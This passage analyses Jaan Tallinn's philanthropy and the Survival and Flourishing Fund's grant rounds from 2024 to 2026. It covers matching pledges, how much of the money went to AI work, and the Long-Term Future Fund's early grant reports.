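Tallinn reports "endpoint grants", by which he appears to mean grants to people and organisations that will use the money themselves rather than pass it on as regrants. He hasn't applied this strictly. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* includes $1.9 million for regranting bodies, one of them the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and he says that some of it probably shouldn't count. This didn't matter to him because he was far above his minimum. It matters more to anyone who adds his figure to LTFF's, since the $1.9 million is almost 9% of his total for the year.

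The totals also differ in whether they include overheads. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reports $23 million for 2022, or $22.9 million without administrative costs. His $44 million for 2023 includes about $0.8 million of administration and software development, while his $51 million for 2024 excludes $2 million of such costs. Excluding these costs in both years, his grants rose 18%, from $43.2 million to $51 million.

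It is also unclear which year Tallinn counts late payments in. His figure of more than $4 million for the first quarter of 2025 excludes 2024 grants that were "slow to disburse", so he seems to count those grants in 2024 even though the money moved in 2025. If so, the $51 million is what he granted for 2024, and he had paid somewhat less than that by the end of December.

In his overview for 2021, Tallinn mentions a large charitable project that he had left out and might report retroactively in 2023 or 2024. He adds that SFF's S-Process could not handle such an amount alone. He doesn't mention the project in his posts for 2022 and 2024, so a later total could include money he committed years earlier.

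None of the yearly figures separates AI from other causes, so the $51 million is not an estimate of Tallinn's AI safety spending. He also supports work on extending human life, for example, though he considers it less important than reducing existential risk.

### The missing $12 million

SFF's lists account for about $39.2 million of Tallinn's money in 2024: $19.86 million in the main round, $2.7 million in the hardware round and $16.61 million through the Initiative Committee. That leaves nearly $12 million of the $51 million unaccounted for, and the overview gives only the total.

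Tallinn could have given the money directly, as he did with $1 million for the MIT group in 2023, or through another programme like Lightspeed Grants. These are the simplest explanations, because gifts made either way could be of any size.

Payments from earlier rounds could also be large enough. When SFF announced the second round of 2023, between $10.9 million and $16.6 million of it was still unpaid, depending on whether Lightspeed had sent out its first tranche. Much of that may have been paid in 2024. But if Tallinn assigns late payments to the year of the grant, as his remark about slow grants suggests, he would have counted that money in 2023.

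Speculation Grants made in late 2024 but settled in the 2025 round can explain only part of the difference. The Speculation Grants on the 2025 list total about $7.67 million, and some of them must have been made in 2025. Counting grants in the year they were made would also remove from the 2024 total any made in 2023 but settled in the 2024 round.

Regrants could instead widen the gap. SFF's $39.2 million includes up to $1.8 million for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund, which all make or arrange grants to others. If Tallinn left that money out of his endpoint grants, the unexplained difference is more than $12 million.

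Press figures don't help settle the matter. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports that Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million through SFF to more than 300 projects. That figure is close both to the $146 million total for SFF's announced rounds from 2019 to 2025, which includes other people's money, and to the $144 million total from Tallinn's own figures for 2020 to 2024, which includes giving outside SFF.

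### Recommendations that may not become grants

Tallinn gave far more in 2024 than that year's rounds recommended, but this doesn't show that he paid all their grants. If a fifth of the $15.02 million outstanding in the main round had never been paid, the round would have delivered about $16.9 million instead of $19.86 million. Tallinn could still have given $51 million over the year, with more of it going elsewhere.

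The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published its 2024 results with its usual warning that some grants "might not happen". In 2025 it changed the wording to say that recommendations "might not be finalized as grants". SFF doesn't say how often a recommendation doesn't become a grant, and its lists don't mark any from 2024 as cancelled.

The Center for Law and AI Risk is the nearest thing to a documented case of a recommended grant going partly unpaid. SFF recommended $134,000 for it in 2024, including $20,000 already paid as a Speculation Grant. Its row has only the word "Pledged" where other rows name the receiving charity, and SFF's cumulative list, which now runs to 2026, still has the same word. The other $114,000 may have been waiting for a charity that could receive it, and may never have been paid. But SFF may equally have paid it and not updated the entry.

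## The 2025 round and its conditional pledges

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended grants worth $34.33 million. Of this, $9.71 million (28%) was in Matching Pledges, which SFF introduced that year. Jaan Tallinn would pay these only if the recipients raised money from other donors, so the final size of the round depended partly on how much they raised over the following year.

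### What the totals contain

SFF divides the round as follows:

| Part of the 2025 round | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ordinary grants, still to be paid | $18.42M |
| Matching Pledges | $8.83M |
| Speculation Grants, already paid | $6.15M |
| Speculation Grants, awarded but not yet paid | $0.05M |
| Speculation Grants, awarded but conditional on matching | $0.88M |
| **Recommended total** | **$34.33M** |
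| Speculation Grants in excess of recommendations | $0.59M |
| **Expected total** | **$34.92M** |

The 88 rows of SFF's table add up to the recommended total. The expected total is 76% higher than the $19.86 million for the 2024 main round. SFF had estimated $10 million to $20 million for the 2025 round, which would have exceeded that range even without the pledges, because the unconditional recommendations alone add up to $24.62 million.

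Much of the overshoot came from the three Recommenders in the Freedom Track. SFF had expected them to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended $13.99 million. The six in the Main Track recommended $14.97 million, also above SFF's estimate, while the three in the Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million, slightly below SFF's estimate. The other $3.58 million came from the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose preferences are the average of everyone else's.

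Recommenders often supported applications from outside their own track, however, so the $13.99 million doesn't measure spending on freedom. Applications aimed only at the Freedom Track received $1.11 million, and those aimed at both special tracks received $10.71 million. About 86% of the round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

A single row of the table can combine several kinds of funding. The largest recommendation was $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. That total included a $95,000 Speculation Grant the project had already received and $500,000 that depended on its fundraising. SFF lists both amounts beneath the total, but not the remaining $1,440,000, which was ordinary funding that Tallinn had yet to pay.

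### How the matching works

In his overview of 2024, Tallinn described what appears to be this programme as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because "SFF funds are getting ridiculously contested".

Applicants can choose to ask for a pledge, but must then set a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25x and 4x, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. The rate is the number of dollars the Funder pays for each dollar from other donors, so a higher rate makes a pledge of the same size easier to claim. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, needed to raise $2,784,000 to claim all of its $696,000 pledge at 0.25x, while the Flourishing Future Foundation needed $90,000 to claim all of its $270,000 pledge at 3x.

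An applicant might still prefer a low rate because it improves the chances of a large recommendation. SFF's algorithm calculates what each applicant would receive without matching and how much the Recommenders value that money. It then estimates how much they would value it together with the outside donations it is expected to attract. The second value divided by the first is the "leverage multiplier", and SFF multiplies every Recommender's marginal value function for that applicant by it. If the multiplier were 1.3, for example, the next dollar for the applicant would count as 30% more valuable. Applicants without a pledge have a multiplier of 1.

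The $9.71 million is therefore a poor estimate of what the same organisations would have received as ordinary grants. Some would probably have received less. The algorithm also accounts for the share of each pledge the applicant is likely to claim. SFF doesn't publish those estimates, and its "total expected to be distributed" includes every pledge in full, so "expected" is misleading.

Applicants also name a baseline, the amount they would like as an ordinary grant before any of the money becomes conditional. Funding above the baseline is a conditional pledge, up to a maximum set by the applicant's rate and fundraising target, and anything beyond that maximum is again an ordinary grant. The baseline probably explains why some pledges are so small. SFF recommended $1,022,000 for a policy centre at the RAND Corporation, and only $22,000 of it was conditional, as one would expect if RAND had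 asked for a baseline of $1 million. By contrast, SFF marks the whole $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as conditional in its cumulative list.

Recipients can count donations from almost anyone except SFF, the round's Funders and any donors they chose to exclude in their applications. The donor doesn't have to know about the pledge. Large foundation grants count the same way as small individual gifts. A grant that a foundation promised before SFF announced the pledge also counts, as long as the money arrives afterwards. GovAI could therefore have met its target with one or two institutional grants that it would have received anyway, and Tallinn would have paid the match without drawing in any new money.

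SFF also matches partial fundraising, so an organisation that raises half of its target can claim half of its pledge, provided that the match for a given quarter is at least $10,000. At GovAI's rate, reaching that minimum requires $40,000 in donations. SFF says that the pledges are not legally binding and that the Funder must approve every payment.

The recipients together had to raise about $15.4 million in outside donations to claim all 29 pledges in full. Most chose a 1x rate, but GovAI, FAR AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure chose 0.25x. These four accounted for 26% of the pledged money and 59% of the outside donations needed.

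### Deadlines and calendar years

The deadlines fall at the ends of four successive quarters. The amounts in the table come from SFF's list of pledges, which doesn't include the $0.88 million in conditional Speculation Grants.

| Deadline | Pledges | Amount pledged | Outside donations needed | Largest pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 4 | $1.88M | $1.78M | MIRI, $1,392,000 |
| 31 March 2026 | 7 | $2.00M | $4.58M | Palisade Research, $928,000 |
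| 30 June 2026 | 7 | $2.40M | $2.22M | PIBBSS, $994,000 |
| 30 September 2026 | 11 | $2.55M | $6.86M | FAR AI, $719,000 |
| **All pledges** | **29** | **$8.83M** | **$15.44M** | |

Sorting the pledges by deadline would put $1.88 million in 2025 and $6.95 million in 2026, but even this puts too much in 2025. Recipients can claim a match only after the end of the quarter in which the donations arrive, and SFF checks the donations before the Funder pays. SFF expected to announce the pledges by the end of September 2025, and earlier donations didn't count, so almost all claims for 2025 donations would have had to wait until January 2026.

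The 2025 total can differ by almost $10 million depending on what it counts. Assigning the whole round to 2025 gives $34.92 million. Counting only payments made in 2025 gives at most about $25.2 million and moves up to $9.71 million to 2026. The 2025 figure could be lower, since Tallinn may have paid some of the ordinary grants in 2026 and Speculators may have made some of their grants in 2024.

All the deadlines have now passed, but recipients could not submit claims for the last quarter until 1 October 2026, so some payments from the 2025 round are likely to come in the last months of 2026 or later.

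SFF continued the programme in its next round, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The cumulative list marks about $9 million of the 2026 recommendations as conditional, across 39 rows. All of this money is from Tallinn and none from Dustin Moskovitz, the other Funder in 2026. If SFF offered similar deadlines again, some of the 2026 money will not reach recipients until 2027.

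### What MIRI raised

MIRI (2025) built its first fundraiser in six years around its SFF pledge. It set a goal of $6 million and told donors that SFF would match the first $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the organization raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors and secured the full match.

MIRI came close to missing a large part of the match. It had received only $514,853 before 25 December, enough to claim about a third of the pledge. It then received $1,287,584 in the final week, including $582,427 on the last day. The deadline may have encouraged people to give, but many donors give at the end of the year anyway, and MIRI had no recent fundraiser to compare this one with. New donors gave 38% of the money, which is some evidence that the fundraiser broadened MIRI's support, one of SFF's aims for the programme.

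Some of the $1.8 million probably didn't qualify for matching. MIRI's figure includes cheques and other donations that it received in early 2026 but recorded under December, whereas SFF requires the money to arrive by the deadline. MIRI's original count in January was just over $1.6 million, very close to the amount it needed. A $10 million gift from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor also came too late to count.

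MIRI's post helps explain the $0.88 million in conditional Speculation Grants. It gives the fundraiser's total, including the match, as $3,402,437 in one place and $3,409,437 in another. The second figure is exactly the sum of the donations and a $1,607,000 match, so the first probably uses a match rounded to $1.6 million. SFF's list of pledges includes only $1,392,000 for MIRI, which is $215,000 less than the match. MIRI's Speculation Grant was also $215,000, so SFF seems to have made that grant conditional too and included it in the match.

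The same thing seems to have happened to $195,000 for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and $150,000 for Lightcone. For both, SFF's cumulative list shows a larger conditional amount than its list of pledges. With MIRI's grant, these total $560,000. SFF doesn't say who was to receive the remaining $320,000 of the $0.88 million.

Adding MIRI's $3.4 million fundraising total to SFF's 2025 total would count Tallinn's $1.6 million twice.

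### Lightcone's half-price match

Lightcone Infrastructure applied for a match at 0.25x, so it needed to raise $2.6 million to receive the full $650,000 pledge. But it told its donors that the match was worth only 12.5%, or $325,000 at most.

Tallinn and SFF's sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, had earlier provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement with the estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, and treated this as an advance on future grants. Lightcone says that Tallinn therefore expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for it, until the withheld amounts total $1.29 million.

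The arrangement appears to cover ordinary grants too. If so, Lightcone would receive only half of the $661,000 that SFF recommended for it without conditions, and its 2025 recommendation of $1,311,000 would bring at most $655,500 in new money. Tallinn isn't necessarily giving Lightcone less overall, since he helped pay the advance, but part of what SFF lists under 2025 was paid earlier, for another purpose.

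It isn't clear how much of the match Lightcone claimed. By June 2026, the page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 in donations. If all of this was eligible and arrived by the March deadline, the match would be about $182,000. But the page doesn't separate donations by date, and Lightcone could have received other eligible gifts that the page doesn't count.

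### How much of the round could have been paid

AI Safety Camp, which runs a remote research programme for people new to the field, had a matching pledge of $110,000 at 1x. Before the March 2026 deadline, it told donors that up to $50,000 of the match remained, so it had apparently raised enough to claim about $60,000.

Without any of the conditional money, the round would come to $25.21 million instead of $34.92 million. The outcomes at MIRI, AI Safety Camp and Lightcone narrow this range a little:

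| Part of the 2025 round | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional recommendations and excess | $25.21M | $25.21M |
| MIRI's match | $1.61M | $1.61M |
| AI Safety Camp's match | $0.06M | $0.11M |
| Lightcone's match | $0 | $0.33M |
| All other conditional money | $0 | $7.34M |
| **Total** | **$26.88M** | **$34.60M** |

Both totals assume that Tallinn completes every unconditional grant and that the successful claims pass SFF's checks. If he also withholds half of Lightcone's ordinary grant, both totals are about $0.33 million too high.

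The actual total is probably closer to the top of the range than to the bottom, because recipients chose their own targets and could count nearly any outside donation, including grants they already expected. They could also claim part of a pledge if they missed the target. But GovAI, FAR AI and the Effective Institutions Project together had to raise about $7.1 million to claim their $1.77 million, so a shortfall at those three alone could significantly lower the total.

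SFF's cumulative list doesn't narrow the range further. It now includes grants from the 2026 round but still marks MIRI's $1,607,000 as conditional. The mark shows that SFF attached a condition to the grant, but not whether the recipient has met it.

### The list of further opportunities

The amounts in SFF's list of further funding opportunities are even less certain than the pledges, because no donor has offered to pay them. After the round, SFF reran its simulation with larger budgets and published what each organisation would have received on top of its actual recommendation. The list has one column for an extra $5 million and another for an extra $15 million.

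The first column is the more reliable guide to what Tallinn might have funded, because he had already specified how much he would defer to each Recommender for the first $5 million beyond his actual budget. SFF had no such instructions for the next $10 million, so it divided that money among the Recommenders in proportion to his existing preferences.

The columns also overlap, because the $15 million includes the first $5 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has $220,000 in the first column and $1,210,000 in the second. In the larger simulation, it would have received at most $1,210,000 on top of its actual recommendation of $548,000. Adding both columns would count the $220,000 twice. The columns total $4.85 million and $14.22 million respectively, slightly less than the simulated budgets, probably because SFF left out most recommendations below $100,000 unless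 they covered at least a tenth of an organisation's request.

Adding the second column to the expected total would raise the 2025 round from $34.92 million to $49.14 million. It would also attribute to Tallinn some grants he never offered. The International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, for example, has $510,000 in the second column but doesn't appear among the round's recommendations.

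SFF asks anyone who makes a large gift because of the list to get in touch. Such gifts would belong in those donors' totals, but they could still increase what Tallinn paid, because many of the listed organisations had pledges to claim. For example, if a reader of the list had given METR $428,000 before the end of September 2026, the gift would have been enough to unlock METR's whole pledge of the same amount.

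## How much Survival and Flourishing Fund money goes to AI

About 86% of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025 went to organisations working on AI, according to the most thorough classification of that round. The share could be from 63% to 90%, depending mainly on how one counts organisations that also work on other subjects. These figures cover all AI work, including some on harms that AI already causes, so the share for preventing an AI catastrophe is lower.

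The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables have no column for cause. They have a purpose column, but the entry in all 88 rows of the 2025 table is "General support", sometimes followed by the name of a team or project. Anyone calculating the share of money that goes to AI therefore has to decide what each organisation does.

### García's count of the 2025 round

The 86% comes from Juan García, who looked at the websites of the 89 organisations he counted in the round and assigned each one or two causes. For each cause, his minimum includes only grants to organisations he was confident work mainly or entirely on it. His maximum adds the full amount granted to every organisation that has the cause as one of two. His best guess is the average of the minimum and the maximum.

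| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Best guess | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17M | $30.62M | $29.40M | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.25M | $2.88M | $2.57M | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.29M | $0.16M | under 1% |
| Various | $1.32M | $2.89M | $2.11M | 6% |

Averaging the minimum and maximum has the same effect as splitting each two-cause organisation's money in half. The gap between the two figures for AI is $2.46 million, the same as the gaps for the other three causes combined, so every two-cause organisation must have had AI as one of its causes. García therefore treated only 7% of the money as mixed and was confident about the rest.

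He doesn't claim to be an authority on most of these organisations, but he would be very surprised if corrections changed the figure for any cause by more than a few percent. He invited criticism, but nobody has posted a correction in the comments or publicly checked his work.

García's total is $103,000 lower than the sum of SFF's table. The grant to Forethought Research was exactly that size, so he may have missed that row. SFF may also have edited its table since, which would explain why he counted 89 organisations and it now has 88 rows. Either way, the difference barely changes the AI share.

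García considered only what each organisation had done in the previous two years, because he had seen many of SFF's recipients move into AI. This is sensible for a 2025 round, but applying his labels to the same organisations' 2020 grants would probably overstate how much went to AI then. His impression is that SFF used to spread its money more widely, with more for reducing the risk of nuclear war and for general disaster resilience, but he hasn't analysed the earlier rounds in the same depth.

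### Five hard cases

García's totals show how he must have classified some of the less obvious recipients. His minimum for biosecurity is $2,254,000, exactly the sum of the grants to SecureDNA and SecureBio. His minimum for "various" is $1,324,000, which matches the sum of the grants to Ovelle Bio, the Vitalism Charity Project, the Topos Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Open Memetics Institute. These five also fit the causes he mentions: fertility, longevity, mathematical research, community building and memetics.

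He also mentions forecasting, but the minimum for "various" is too small to include both Ovelle Bio and Metaculus, a forecasting site, so Metaculus was probably one of the organisations he split between AI and "various". If so, he must have counted Lightcone Infrastructure entirely as AI, because the split organisations received only $1.57 million altogether.

| Recipient, 2025 | Recommendation | García's probable treatment |
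|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | All biosecurity |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | All AI |
| Metaculus | $750,000 | Half AI, half various |
| Ovelle Bio | $667,000 | All various |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | $220,000 | All various |

SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from obtaining dangerous sequences. García seems right to count it as biosecurity, because the screening would be useful without AI. One could still argue that it has become AI safety work, since AI might help someone design a pathogen. The classification matters because this was the fourth-largest recommendation of the round and makes up more than half of his biosecurity figure.

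Lightcone's grant is harder to classify. On the website of Lightcone Commons, its platform for coordinating donors, Lightcone says it runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, and has spent much of the last decade building infrastructure where people who disagree can share ideas. AI safety researchers use LessWrong and Lighthaven heavily, but so do people with other interests, and general support pays for both groups' use. Counting half of the grant as AI money would lower García's AI share from 86% to 84%, and counting none of it would lower the share to 82%.

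Lightcone is also the receiving charity for four other recipients in the 2025 table: AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, and the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Their grants add up to $1,197,000. Someone who totaled the grants by receiving charity would credit Lightcone with $2.5 million and might then assign all of it to the same cause.

Metaculus asks people to forecast events in many fields, including AI, so counting half of its funding as AI spending is reasonable. Counting all or none of it would raise or lower the total by about one percentage point.

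The two remaining organisations are Ovelle Bio, which works on fertility, and the Vitalism Charity Project, which works on longevity. Neither would ordinarily count as an AI organisation. At least two Recommenders wanted to publicly disown the recommendation for Ovelle. Using the expected total, which includes the Vitalism Charity Project's larger Speculation Grant, would hardly change the AI share, because about half of the round's excess went to AI organisations.

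### A strict rule and a broad rule

The five hard cases matter less than a larger group of policy and research organisations that García mostly counted as AI. Sorting all 88 rows under two rules shows how much this larger group matters. The strict rule counts a recipient as AI only if AI is clearly its main subject, based on its name, listed purpose or well-known work. The broad rule counts every recipient except those that clearly work on something else.

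The 52 recipients that count under the strict rule received $21.68 million, or 63% of the round. Under the broad rule, the total is $30.95 million, or 90%. The broad rule excludes only seven recipients: SecureDNA, SecureBio, Ovelle Bio, the Vitalism Charity Project, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Open Memetics Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED).

The 29 recipients in between received $9.27 million. More than half of this went to six of them:

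- $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure
- $1,022,000 for the RAND Corporation's Technology and Security Policy Center
- $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation
- $750,000 for Metaculus
- $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab
- $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Others are in this group because their names say little about their work, such as Medronho ($564,000) and Missing Measures ($338,000).

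Some organisations work on several subjects. The website that hosts the Foresight Institute's call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, lists the institute's focus areas as secure AI, neurotechnology, longevity, nanotechnology, space and "existential hope". Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a Freedom Track Recommender in 2024 and 2025, lists the Effective Institutions Project twice in his guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, once for its flagship initiatives and once as an adviser to donors. He also warns that Recommenders have too little time to investigate every promising application and have to rely on heuristics, so even the people who chose the grants may not have known exactly how a recipient divided its work.

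García's best guess is about $7.7 million above the strict figure, so he effectively counted five sixths of the middle group as AI. Because he had looked at the websites, his 86% is the better single estimate, and the 63% is best treated as a minimum.

All these shares include Matching Pledges in full. None of the seven organisations outside the broad rule had a pledge, so any unclaimed pledge would lower the AI share. If recipients had claimed none of the pledges, the broad share would be 86% instead of 90%.

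### The spreadsheet for 2024

A spreadsheet of the 2024 main round lists $14.99 million for AI out of $19.39 million in recommended grants, which suggests an AI share of 77%. Its column of causes is headed "Topic (Guessed)". García probably made the spreadsheet, since he mentions having done a shallower analysis of the 2024 recommendations.

The spreadsheet total is $382,500 higher than SFF's own recommended total of $19.01 million. The entire difference arises because the spreadsheet includes ten recipients missing from SFF's published table, with recommendations totaling $896,000, but lacks Lightcone's $513,500.

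The spreadsheet seems to be based on an earlier version of SFF's table. For example, it lists $505,000 for "Cassandra Research", where SFF now lists the same amount for the AI Futures Project. Eight of the ten missing recipients already had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, so SFF had nothing more to pay them. The other two were the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford ($252,000) and a programme on the risks of commercial AI at the Social Science Research Council ($244,000). These two recommendations may never have become grants, but SFF doesn't explain why they are absent.

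The 77% is also wrong by the spreadsheet's own figures. The rows whose topic mentions AI, even with a question mark, add up to only $13.84 million in the recommendations column. The $14.99 million must therefore come from another column, which uses the Speculation Grant wherever it was larger than the recommendation and totals $21.06 million. $14.99 million is 71% of that total.

Even 71% is probably too low, because the spreadsheet lists no topic for 24 recipients, including MIRI, and only a question mark for four others. These 28 rows total $2.16 million. Comparing 71% for 2024 with 86% for 2025 would exaggerate how far SFF moved towards AI, because García classified the 2025 grants much more carefully.

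Applying the strict and broad rules to SFF's published tables gives a fairer comparison:

| SFF grants | Total | AI, strict rule | AI, broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 main round | $19.01M | $11.34M (60%) | $18.24M (96%) |
| 2024 chip hardware round | $4.10M | $4.10M (100%) | $4.10M (100%) |
| 2024 Initiative Committee | $16.61M | $10.28M (62%) | $14.91M (90%) |
| **All 2024 grants** | **$39.72M** | **$25.71M (65%)** | **$37.25M (94%)** |
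| 2025 round | $34.33M | $21.68M (63%) | $30.95M (90%) |

On these figures, AI's share did not rise between 2024 and 2025. The broad share of the main round fell, mostly because SecureDNA's recommendation grew from $128,000 to $1.5 million. The shift that García describes could still be real, since it concerns rounds before 2024.

The 2024 figures also include money for other grantmakers. The $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund counts as AI under the strict rule because that fund supports only AI work. Money for Longview Philanthropy and Manifund counts only under the broad rule because they can direct it to several causes.

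One clear exception to the AI focus in 2024 is Balsa, which received $33,000, all from the Freedom Track. Its fundraising letter, published in Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (2026), is about reforming the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports. The Initiative Committee made larger grants outside AI, including $1 million for the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and $300,000 for the statistics website Our World in Data.

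### AI work that is not about catastrophe

An AI grant is not necessarily meant to prevent catastrophe. SFF's Fairness Track is the most obvious place to look for AI grants with other aims. In that track, SFF asks how AI could help people with little power and invites work on monopolies in AI, discrimination, and who takes part in governing the technology.

The track recommended $2.26 million in 2024. Nearly two thirds of that, $1.45 million, went to seven recipients that no other track supported:

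- $365,000 for Emma Pierson's work at the University of California, Berkeley
- $326,000 for the AI Governance Lab at Brown University
- $296,000 for the Basis Research Institute
- $258,000 for an organisation called JUSTICE
- $163,000 for the Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab, through the University of Rhode Island's foundation
- $38,000 for Vanderbilt University
- $5,000 for Foxglove, a legal non-profit

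Several of these look like work on how AI affects society now, though "general support" doesn't rule out research on larger risks.

In 2025 the Fairness Track recommended less, $1.8 million, and its choices were closer to everyone else's. Its largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, and it recommended $170,000 for FAR AI, both established AI safety organisations. It was the sole supporter of only three recipients: the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000), Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University ($170,000) and a collaboration between the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity ($141,000). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is devoted to existential risk, so even for these three grants, the track doesn't reliably indicate what the money is for.

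Excluding recipients that only the Fairness Track supported lowers the broad share from 96% to 88% in 2024, and from 90% to 89% in 2025. This is a rough way to separate catastrophic risk from other AI work, because it wrongly removes some recipients and fails to remove others, such as FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, which received $75,000 from the Initiative Committee in 2024. But it suggests that the Fairness Track's distinctive choices had little effect on the 2025 share.

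Knowing that a grant came through the Freedom Track is even less useful for determining its purpose. The track's Recommenders supplied $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, which does AI safety research, but they also supported the Charter Cities Institute in 2024.

Applicants could also flag their own applications for the special tracks. In 2025, applications flagged for fairness alone received $3.6 million, twice what the Fairness Recommenders gave to all applicants. Those with neither flag received $18.91 million. But applicants had a reason to choose as many tracks as they plausibly could, since more Recommenders might then notice them.

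One could instead classify grants by the donor's reasons. Shapira (2026), a Main Track Recommender that year, writes in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn's first priority is reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Tallinn divides that work into restrictive efforts, such as limits on training runs and a global off switch, and constructive ones, which try to make things go well if AI arrives anyway. The constructive efforts include AI for health and ways to improve collective intelligence.

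On that view, Metaculus could count in full as work on AI extinction risk, because forecasting may help people make better decisions together. So could a 2026 grant of $297,000 for a project called HealthcareAI at Berkeley, although hardly anyone outside SFF would call it AI safety. This approach fairly describes why Tallinn gives, but it is less suitable for estimating how much money AI safety researchers receive, which depends on how recipients use their grants.

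### The 2026 round

SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for applications divided this as follows:

| Part of the 2026 plan | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main Track | $10M to $20M |
| Freedom Track | $2M to $4M |
| Fairness Track | $2M to $4M |
| Climate change | $2M to $4M |
| Animal welfare | $2M to $4M |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | $2M to $4M |

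The three tracks make up the Main Round, so the plan for that round was $14 million to $28 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has listed 115 recommendations for 2026, totaling $63.14 million. That is slightly below the $63.64 million SFF expects to distribute, perhaps because the list leaves out Speculation Grants in excess of recommendations.

Tallinn accounts for $34.1 million of the listed amount, including about $9 million in Matching Pledges. His total alone exceeds the top of SFF's estimate. Dustin Moskovitz supplies the other $29 million. The call for applications named Tallinn as the only Funder, so the spring estimate could not have included Moskovitz's money.

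AI's share is $30.77 million (49% of the round) under the strict rule and $57.99 million (92%) under the broad rule. The strict share is much lower than in 2025, but this doesn't show that SFF moved away from AI. The middle group is larger because the list has many new or little-known names. One of them, Oath Technologies, has the second-largest recommendation of the round, $2,975,000. If five sixths of the middle group is AI work, as García's judgments imply for 2025, AI's 2026 share would be about 85%.

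Classifying Lightcone is a bigger problem in 2026 than it was in 2025. Its recommendation of $3,682,000 is the largest of the round, and Moskovitz supplies just over $3 million of it. Counting Lightcone as AI raises the 2026 AI share by almost six percentage points.

The two Funders' money also went to different causes. About 15% of Moskovitz's money is for recipients that clearly work on something other than AI, compared with 2% of Tallinn's. Moskovitz supplies most of the money for these five:

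| Recipient, 2026 | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation | $190,000 | $1,168,000 |
| SecureBio | $31,000 | $896,000 |
| Less Death | $13,000 | $740,000 |
| SecureDNA | $30,000 | $662,000 |
| ALLFED | $111,000 | $562,000 |

Tallinn alone had funded SecureDNA's $1.5 million the year before. So, at least under the broad rule, the AI share of all SFF's 2026 money would understate how much of Tallinn's money goes to AI and overstate how much of Moskovitz's does.

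The list includes no grants from the three theme rounds. SFF expects to announce their results by the end of November 2026 and to pay the grants by the end of March 2027. Tallinn is the planned Funder, but each round has its own Recommenders with experience in its subject. SFF created the themes partly to support work that its earlier rounds tended not to fund.

If the theme rounds distribute $6 million to $12 million and none of that money counts as AI, the broad share for 2026 will fall from 92% to between 77% and 84%. The fall may be smaller because SFF says it is particularly interested in projects that connect AI with climate change or animal welfare, though it will consider others. SFF also presents human self-enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI, so a classification based on the donor's reasons might count that whole round as AI.

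SFF also offers money for AI work outside these rounds. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #189* an SFF prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another. At $20 million, the prize would exceed all three theme rounds combined.

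## Long-Term Future Fund reports from 2017 to 2022

The reports in the table below list about $3.8 million in grants that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made between August 2018 and the end of 2020. That is roughly 11% of the just under $35 million that EA Funds counts in total LTFF grants, so the fund granted most of its money after 2020.

| Report | Payout date or month | Grantees | Total | Sum for the year |
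|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 15 August 2018 | 4 | $917,002 | |
| November 2018 | 30 November 2018 | 4 | $95,500 | $1.01M |
| April 2019 | 21 March 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | |
| August 2019 | August 2019 | – | $415,697 | |
| November 2019 | 22 November 2019 | 15 | $466,000 | $1.76M |
| April 2020 | 15 April 2020 | 13 | $488,350 | |
| November 2020 | November 2020 | 11 | up to $505,000 | up to $0.99M |

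The last total is a maximum because Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* report for November 2020 gives "up to" $355,000 for ten projects and up to $150,000 for another grant made outside the usual cycle. Even so, the sum for 2020 is probably too low, because LTFF also took applications until 12 June 2020, and any grants from that call would fall between the two reports listed for the year.

The table omits any 2017 LTFF grants and has no totals for 2021 or 2022. Yearly figures for 2021 and 2022 have to come from the fund's public grants database or later reports.

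### One manager, then five

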